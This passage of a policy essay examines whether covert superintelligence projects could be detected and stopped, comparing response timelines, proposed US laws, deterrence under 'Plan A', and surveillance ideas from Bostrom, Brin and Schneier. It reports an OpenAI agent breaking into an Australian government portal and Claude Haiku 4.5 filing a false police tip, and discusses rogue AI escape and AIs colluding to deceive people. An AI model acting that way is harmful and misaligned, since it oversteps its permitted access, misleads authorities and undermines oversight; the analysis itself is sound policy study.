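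A lone builder who wants a superintelligence for private purposes may not be racing anyone, and could finish far behind others and still cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to races in which a loser's failed tests can also cause disasters, and find that everyone then takes fewer precautions, because a careless rival can undo the benefit of being careful. But the loser in that model is a state responding to another state, and a change in the leader's behaviour might not affect a person nobody knows about.

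For a small builder, enmity and decisiveness matter less than how much hardware the published methods require. If a dangerous AI still needs tens of thousands of chips, publication would help inspectors more than small builders. If a few hundred chips became enough, a small builder could use the published methods outside the data centres that inspectors monitor.

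## Once a dangerous project is seen, can it be stopped?

A satellite image or an informer's tip doesn't stop anyone from building an AI. Somebody has to detect the evidence and judge what it means, somebody with authority has to decide what to do, and police, soldiers or engineers then have to do it. An intervention succeeds only if

detecting + judging + deciding + acting < the time the project needs.

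A group with 300 smuggled H100s would need about 96 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If investigators noticed the group on day 30 of the run, they would have about 66 days left to do everything else needed to stop it.

### Two incidents that companies reported late

Recent incidents at large AI companies give some idea of how long the early steps take. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

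| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

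If the group with 300 chips had started training on the day of the breach, it would have had four days of training left when the prime minister's office heard about it. OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and then took about another month to tell anyone in Australia. The prime minister said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government added nine days, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public.

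In a similar case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

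Neither incident did much harm, so neither shows how fast people would respond to an obvious emergency. But both companies kept records of what their agents had done and were willing to report it, and it still took almost three months for the news to reach the people who needed it. A covert project would not report itself, so outsiders would have to find it without access to its records. Even with its own records, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. The known cases may also make detection look faster than it is, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

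### How quickly a government can act

A government can act within a few hours when the target is a known company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter, received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, that barred all foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer that night.

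The government was less convincing in judging the danger. Its letter gave no details, but officials said they had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. Outsiders had little way to tell whether the order had averted a danger or been a mistake. The order restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones.

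The proposed Frontier Act, which also contains disclosure rules, would create a more specific power to halt a model. So would a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October.

| | Export controls, as used in June | Frontier Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
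| Grounds | National security | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| What the order can stop | Access by foreign nationals | Development, release and internal use | Release or use |

Under the Frontier Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, according to a summary from the office of Representative Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The bill is weaker on gathering evidence, because it gives officials no power to demand documents. Only the independent auditors of the largest developers (about five companies) would have to report an imminent danger to the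 Secretary within 72 hours.

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that auditors would have to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but would need no licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The order of 12 June supports this, since the government didn't have to persuade a judge first. But a court would have examined the government's evidence, which Anthropic said it received only verbally. Judges can issue emergency orders within a day, so proving the danger would be harder than getting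 a quick ruling.

Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the Frontier Act as introduced on 23 July and pending in a House committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Anthropic told lawmakers in October that it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. On 7 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had not read the text, described it as something short of a formal bill and admitted mistakes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

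Both proposals require the danger to be imminent, which the Frontier Act text published by Representative Trahan's office defines as "present or impending". This requirement makes sense for a finished model that somebody is about to release, but imminent danger is much harder to show for a half-trained model whose abilities nobody has measured. An official who waits for proof may get it only after training is over. If Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, there might be almost no time between the first convincing evidence and the catastrophe.

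The Frontier Act's emergency power would not reach most small actors either. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take the group with 300 H100s about 26 years. Police could raid such a group in a morning, but they would have to suspect a crime to get a warrant, and training an AI is not in itself a crime in the United States. Under a rule like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would make any unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents illegal, police would only have to count the chips, without showing that the model was dangerous.

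### North Korea's nuclear programme

A project sometimes continues even when inspectors detect a violation early. North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990. Samples taken by the agency's inspectors in 1992 indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency referred the case to the United Nations Security Council in April.

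In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, and the freeze lasted eight years. After the deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA had asked to see the two sites.

Detection took less than a year, and other governments then had plenty of time to respond. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994, but an attack could have started a war that killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. Detection still helped, because negotiators knew which reactor to shut down and inspectors could check that it stayed shut. An AI project that needed only months would leave little time for such negotiations, and a government that agreed to stop could keep a copy of the model weights on a drive.

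Once a lone builder's project has been found and a law forbids it, the police should be able to stop it easily, because the builder has no army to deter them. The exception is a project that a government chooses to protect. If a state is running the project covertly, deciding to act against it may be harder than finding it.

### Who settles a dispute under Plan A?

Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments destroy each other's AI chips if the deal collapsed. This is meant to work like nuclear deterrence, because a government that cheated would lose the chips it hoped would give it an advantage.

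A critic on an online forum objected that the plan describes this threat in detail but has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone carries it out. In the scenario, a training method is allowed unless most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The critic pointed out that governments usually sign agreements, such as those of the World Trade Organization, to get something more predictable than a contest of strength. Without a procedure for settling disputes, they might refuse to put a growing part of their economies at a rival's mercy. A country that depended less on AI chips could also start the mutual destruction on purpose, because it would lose less.

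The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect because the warning of an AI catastrophe might be the opinion of a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Radar can detect missiles in the air, and both sides know what that means. If the experts disagreed, a government would worry that the other side might misread the evidence or use it as a pretext.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it best to leave most of it open. The author invited the critic to suggest something better, and argued that research transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. The critic answered that governments would be less likely to sign a deal without a set procedure. The author's reply reasonably defends the deal once it exists, but it doesn't overcome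 that objection. The critic also suspected that any procedure acceptable to the United States would be unacceptable to China, and vice versa, so it may be hard to agree on one.

Another critic argued that evidence doesn't stop a project unless someone acts on it. If the auditors' figures for chips don't add up, somebody has to decide whether this is a clerical error or a sign of a covert project. Even when the monitoring works, people may explain away what it finds. The AI Futures Project's own account of how Plan A could fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate risks because they want their projects to succeed.

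Plan A relies mainly on incentives, since the threat to the chips means that deliberate cheating would not benefit the people in charge, whatever their character. The critic accepted this for things that inspectors can count, but not for ambiguous evidence, and proposed that officials commit themselves to standards such as telling the truth even when it hurts their interests. It is unclear who would hold them to these standards. Governments could remove some of the discretion by agreeing on triggers beforehand, such as an automatic inspection whenever more than a certain number of chips went missing. This would speed up judgments and decisions but cause more false alarms. Such a trigger would be hard to write for a worrying research result.

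The threat to destroy chips also does nothing to deter a small actor, who has no national stock of chips to lose.

### Using the warning to build defences

Even if nobody can stop a capability from spreading, people can prepare for it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes this case in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the leading developers first reach a capability and when it becomes widely available. Toner argues that society should use that time to build defences, because trying to keep the capability from everyone else indefinitely would fail or require very intrusive controls.

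Transparency could give defenders more warning before a dangerous capability spreads. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and Kokotajlo guesses that companies wait another three to nine months before they announce a capability. If companies disclosed each capability as soon as they found it, defenders would have 7 to 13 months' warning instead of about four, provided the disclosure didn't help others catch up sooner. Defenders would have longer, probably several years, if a small actor had to train the capability from scratch.

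How much time defenders need depends on the defence. A software company can fix a known flaw within days, though its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine. Requiring every company that makes DNA to screen its orders for dangerous sequences could take years of legislation in many countries. Defenders would need to start work on the slower defences before a dangerous capability appeared.

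*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an engineered virus, DNA screening might prevent the attack, better ventilation and masks would reduce infections, and vaccines and hospitals would limit the deaths. None of these measures has to work perfectly. The author who defended Plan A on the forum thought that without a ban on open-weight models, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, but that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

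These defences are less promising against a superintelligence. Defenders can prepare for misuse because they have some idea of what people will try, and because a person using an AI still has to obtain materials and avoid mistakes. A superintelligence might find a method nobody had considered and could look for the weakest layer. If it took control permanently, nobody could repair the damage afterwards.

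Some of the same work would still help against weaker systems, or early in a takeover. An AI that escaped from a small group would need more computers and money, and better security would make both harder to steal. METR found that a rogue deployment could not survive a serious effort to shut it down, which suggests that such obstacles still mattered in early 2026, though they may not for long.

Resilience might protect people from a small actor's superintelligence if others had already built more capable AI that they could control. They could use that AI to find weaknesses and help repair them during the years before individuals could afford to train a superintelligence. This assumes that the leading developers know how to make their AI safe and that defence isn't much harder than attack. If a small group found a new method and built superintelligence first, others wouldn't have those years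 to prepare.

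## Would preventing a lone builder require mass surveillance?

If nobody can build defences against an individual's superintelligence in time, the remaining option is to stop the individual from building it. As long as that requires a data centre, inspectors can watch for it there. If ordinary hardware became powerful enough, a dangerous builder's machine would look like everyone else's, and governments would have to watch people to find it.

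Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed existing proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They warned that a conceptual breakthrough might let human-level AI run on far less hardware, and that people could then copy it cheaply. They counted regulation among the most promising responses in the medium term, but put more hope in AI that is safe by design in the long term. They cite an article in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a "global AI nanny" to delay superintelligence until people understood it better. Such a nanny would presumably have to see what everyone was doing.

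### Bostrom's easy nukes

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could keep his colleagues from publishing only by explaining the danger, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the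 banned students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities lie in ruins, nobody has electricity, and the police rely on informers and frequent raids on homes.

A gaming card is more like the glass than the plutonium, because millions of people own one for innocent reasons. But the comparison with AI is loose, since nobody has found a way to build a superintelligence on a gaming card. Bostrom mentions superintelligence mainly as an example of a race between powerful developers, so applying his "easy nukes" scenario to home-built AI goes beyond his paper.

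His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

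- States can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

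### Why a tiny share of people is enough

Suppose N people are able to do something catastrophic, and each has an independent chance p of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million, the results are as follows.

| People able to do it | Chance of an attempt within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
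| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | 99.995% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | Practically 100% |

Making people slightly less destructive hardly helps once N is large. With 10 million capable people, halving p reduces the yearly chance of at least one attempt only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Without that reduction, they would make about ten attempts a year, and the police would have to stop 99.9% of them to keep the yearly chance of a successful one below 1%.

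The formula assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. A famous attempt could inspire imitators, and a frightening accident could put many people off at once. Many attempts would also fail. But these corrections would have to be very large to make the scenarios in the last rows of the table safe.

For AI, p could be much higher than one in a million, because a builder might not intend any harm. Someone might build a superintelligence at home to cure diseases or get rich, wrongly believing it was safe. Bostrom calls the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". If many well-meaning people separately judge a risky act, the one who most underestimates the danger may go ahead. If each capable person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year, 1,000 capable people would give a 63% chance of at least one attempt that year. Byrnes expects there to be tens of thousands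 of capable people once the right method is public.

Optimists of this kind would be easier to deter than people who want to destroy the world, since most of them want to avoid prison. A law against dangerous training runs might stop many of them without constant surveillance if violators had a moderate chance of getting caught, but it would do little to stop the others.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom argues that a society facing easy nukes would need "preventive policing", the ability to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. To show how far this might go, he imagines that everyone must wear a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the video and sound in real time. If something looked suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station would check the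 feed and could question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. The system would blur intimate body parts and reveal identities only when an investigation needed them.

Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of what a working system would cost. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

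Bostrom also considers milder versions. Only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, or an anonymous feed might go to 100 random citizens, who would vote on whether to investigate. A government could also build the system in advance and keep most of it switched off. He takes this option seriously because building a reliable system would take many years, while a new danger might give only hours or days of warning. But he admits that a standby system risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a warning that even home cameras that police could activate only with a warrant would be hard to dismantle and very useful to a later government that wanted to abuse them.

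### What would a monitor see?

According to Bostrom, whether such policing works depends on how long the dangerous act takes, how observable it is, and whether monitors can tell it from behaviour nobody wants to ban. Training an AI on home hardware might take weeks, which would give the police some time. The other two conditions are much less favourable. The tag's cameras would capture the builder's screen despite any encryption, but monitors would see somebody writing code and have to recognise one dangerous learning method among millions of harmless projects.

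Even a very good detector would flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 million people own capable hardware and 100 of them are building something dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of dangerous builders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag, on average, 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one. There would still be a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 builders escaped notice.

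Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Investigating people is less drastic, but a government worried about home-built AI would have to start doing it before any disaster. If Byrnes is right about how little warning a new method would give, there might be no survivable disaster to learn from.

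### Brin's two cities

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that surveillance is coming but cares most about who controls it. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he imagines two cities with a camera on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, every citizen can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters. Crime has fallen in both, but in the second an officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because countless people may be watching.

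Brin believes that laws against surveillance would mostly take cameras away from ordinary people, while the rich, the police and the technically skilled kept theirs. He therefore puts accountability before privacy, though he expects that people who can watch the powerful will also be able to defend some privacy. He compares this to a restaurant, where diners rarely stare because others would see them doing it. If the owner put up paper screens, a voyeur could make a small hole and stare without getting caught. Brin (2008) complains that critics treat his book as an argument for ending privacy, when it is about helping people defend their privacy.

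Radical transparency would do little to catch someone building an AI at home. In Brin's open city, homes are "sacrosanct", and the city bans cameras from some indoor places. Neighbours could watch a builder carry hardware through the front door, but not see what it was computing. They could see more only if the city opened homes to everyone, which would destroy the privacy that Brin hopes to save.

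A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, suggests ways to make mass surveillance turn out better. It argues that privacy laws can't be relied on, because they failed to stop the US National Security Agency from spying. It recommends instead that people insist on knowing who uses their data, film the police, put cameras in boardrooms, and repeal laws that would be intolerable if always enforced. It also says that if someone watched every person and every gram of uranium, the plans for the atomic bomb would no longer need to be secret, though it concedes that this may be excessive.

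The AI Futures Project's plan similarly relies on published training methods being less dangerous when governments control nearly all the chips. But unlike computers, uranium is rare and has few household uses. If home computers were enough for a dangerous training run, the equivalent of watching "every gram" would be watching every computer. Publishing the methods without that surveillance would leave nothing to stop anyone able to follow them.

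According to the post, surveillance-enabled totalitarianism is the biggest risk, but no democracy appears to have become totalitarian through mass surveillance. This is only mildly reassuring, because no democracy has had surveillance as complete as the freedom tag would provide.

Brin addressed the small-actor problem more directly in a talk for the Foresight Institute, *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*. According to the institute's summary, he discussed "small kills all", the idea that technology lets small groups do massive damage. Some Chinese intellectuals use this idea to justify central control. Brin replied that rigid hierarchies can be stable but are "stupid", because leaders who suppress criticism don't learn of their mistakes. He preferred *reciprocal accountability*, in which people and institutions compete and expose one another's errors.

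This works well when people can survive and correct errors. Markets recover from failed companies, and scientists discard bad theories. A superintelligence that took control permanently would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so critics would have to expose the project before it finished. Brin gives a strong reason not to trust a single watcher, but he doesn't show that many watchers would find one hidden builder in time.

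### AIs that watch one another

Brin's later proposal would have AIs do much of the watching instead of people. He introduced it in Wired, in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, and summarised it on his blog in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin 2023). He thinks humans will soon be too slow to catch a cheating AI, so other AIs will have to do it. They would compete for rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, by reporting one another's misdeeds. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Reason magazine, he compares them to lawyers, whom people already hire to oppose one another.

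For this to work, each AI would need a separate identity. Brin proposes that every AI above a certain level keep a "Soul Kernel" in one identifiable piece of hardware. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rival AIs could check the kernel, much as someone checks a driver's licence. Weaker AIs would need a stronger, registered one to vouch for them. People and AIs would refuse to do business with any system that failed the check.

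This might restrain an AI that needed customers or had to rent computers, but it would do much less to restrain one running secretly on its builder's own machine, because that AI would have no reason to identify itself. Refusing to do business with it would have an effect only when it tried to get money or hardware, and by then it might be able to steal them. Brin also wants the AIs to be roughly equal in strength. If a new method let one get far ahead, its rivals might not understand what it was doing. AIs with similar interests might also cooperate to deceive people. Brin writes that he doesn't know whether the idea will work.

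If large developers built capable, trustworthy AIs first, those AIs could look for intrusions and theft without anyone inspecting every home.

### Could a tyranny last forever?

Bostrom acknowledges that a surveillance system that could stop every dangerous builder could also stop every rebellion, and that people who felt constantly on the record might become bland and conformist. If a world government fell under the control of a harmful ideology, it might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live. In the 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan similarly warned that a totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours to be compared with.

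Small risks add up across many governments, as they do across many lone builders. If 190 governments each had a surveillance system, and each had a 0.1% chance a year of using it to establish a tyranny, the chance of this happening somewhere would be 17% within a year and 85% within ten. A single world system would have fewer chances to go wrong, but a global tyranny would be worse than one in a single country, and there would be nobody outside it to help.

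Mutual visibility would make a slide into tyranny harder to hide. Citizens with access to the monitoring stations could see officers following journalists or opposition politicians. But they would need courts, elections or loyal soldiers to act on what they saw. A government that already controlled those could turn off the public's cameras and keep its own. Even a fair and open system might oppress people if most voters wanted it to. Brin recognised this danger in his talk and hoped that a culture that disliked nosiness would prevent it.

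Bostrom proposes a different safeguard, "structured transparency". The system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This suits private homes better than Brin's open cameras, because it doesn't show everyone's life to everyone else. But the parties would have to stay independent for as long as the system existed, and the public couldn't easily check whether they had.

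Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh these dangers. Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that people who look for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new disadvantages. Looking for disadvantages is particularly important for a system designed to be permanent, since any drawback overlooked at the start might be impossible to remove later.

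### When the watcher is stronger than the watched

Security expert Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, argues that seeing one another doesn't make people equal. A police officer who demands your identification can use it to search databases, open a record on you or add you to a terrorist watch list. Seeing the officer's identification gives you no comparable power. Schneier suggests treating existing power as an exponent that determines how much power someone gains from new information. If the officer's exponent is 2 and yours is 1, doubling what each of you knows multiplies the officer's power by four and yours by two.

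He concludes that forcing openness on government is generally good and forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad. In one of his examples, a 17-year-old suspect secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect seven years in prison instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury.

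Brin and Schneier both want cameras on the police. In his reply to Schneier, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin argues that markets, science and democracy all work better when people know more. The two disagree about whether being able to watch the police makes up for being watched by them. For AI, Schneier's rule supports making large companies disclose what they are doing, because this reduces their advantage over the public. It counts against inspecting home computers, because the state would be learning about people much weaker than itself. Letting those people see the inspectors' records would help them prove abuse, but they would still have less power than the police.

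### Restraint also needs someone to decide

Preventing dangerous AI could concentrate power even if nobody watched private homes. Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power in 2020 and now works at Anthropic, supports slowing AI development when safety requires it. But in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* he worries that many international schemes for slowing it would concentrate power. Someone would have to stop dangerous projects, allow safety research to continue and decide when developers could build more capable models. Carlsmith doubts that a world government with a monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI.

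He also warns that other catastrophes could happen during a delay. In one example he puts their combined risk at 0.1% a year, and argues that delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than that each year. The risk of lasting tyranny could be added to the same calculation. If a global surveillance system had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the risk would be about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. A government might reasonably accept a 1% risk to gain time for safety research. But the danger from home computers would grow as hardware improved, so surveillance meant to prevent it might have to continue indefinitely.

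Publishing the evidence behind each decision would help outsiders object to bad ones, but it would not give them a vote. Carlsmith worries mainly about who holds the power, so a scheme would also have to divide that power, for instance among several governments and courts that could overrule one another.

### Krier's critique of Plan A

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, made a similar complaint about the AI Futures Project's Plan A. He argues that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and he objects to taps on data-centre networks and to the power to shut down 90% of training compute. He says the plan's monitoring is designed to catch people who break the agreement, not officials who abuse it. The group answered him in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

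The authors reply that the US government can already see inside data centres if it wants to. It can also direct companies under the Defense Production Act and block their models with export controls. They argue that network taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see what only the US government can see now. They also think governments would find it harder to bully companies if everyone could examine the evidence.

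The US government's order to Anthropic in June supports part of this reply, because officials already had the power to act, and published evidence would have made the order easier to judge. But legal powers can still be hard to use. One reader points out that a government that tried to take control of the companies would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. A standing agreement with monitoring equipment already in place would remove some of these difficulties.

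Krier also doubts that the public could really see what Chinese regulators were doing. The reply explains why China might want a deal, but doesn't address this doubt. That is a serious gap, because transparency is mutual only if people on both sides can safely look and complain. In the comments, a co-author concedes that Plan A would increase government involvement in AI, and that this is a real disadvantage for anyone who expects governments to use the power badly.

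Krier prefers trial and error and a variety of competing institutions, with precautions for a few narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap. The authors expect AI to become vastly more capable than people, though gradually. Much of the argument about government power follows from that disagreement. If Krier is right, societies would have time to correct mistakes, and neither Plan A nor a freedom tag would be worth its drawbacks.

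### Watching clusters and watching homes

The reply to Krier is about data centres and would not justify monitoring home computers. Governments don't routinely see what people do on home computers, so monitoring them would give the state a large new power.

| | Limit on large clusters | Limit on home computers |
|---|---|---|
| People under watch | Data-centre owners, cloud companies and AI developers | Anyone with a capable machine |
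| What inspectors examine | Chip sales, electricity use, buildings and records of large jobs | Programs, files and perhaps everything on the screen |
| Where they look | Industrial sites | Homes |
| What they can afford to miss | A few stray chips | Almost nothing |
| Who can check the inspectors | Rival governments, auditors, courts and the press | Mainly courts and auditors, because publishing the evidence would expose private lives |

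The first column resembles the supervision that many industries already accept. The second would need something close to Bostrom's freedom tag, unless computers could reliably block dangerous work. MIRI's draft treaty would not monitor home computers, but would restrict research into more efficient methods instead. This would affect fewer people, but it would police what scientists study and publish, which is also a serious loss of liberty. It would also miss anyone who worked alone and published nothing.

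Governments might also avoid watching homes if chipmakers stopped selling powerful processors to the public and people rented computing power from supervised providers instead. Inspectors would then have to check only those providers. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biotechnology, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. However, people who had to rent computing power would lose much of their ability to compute in private, and the providers would gain power over them. Governments would also have to introduce the rule years before anyone knew whether ordinary hardware was enough to build dangerous AI, because the processors people already owned would keep working.
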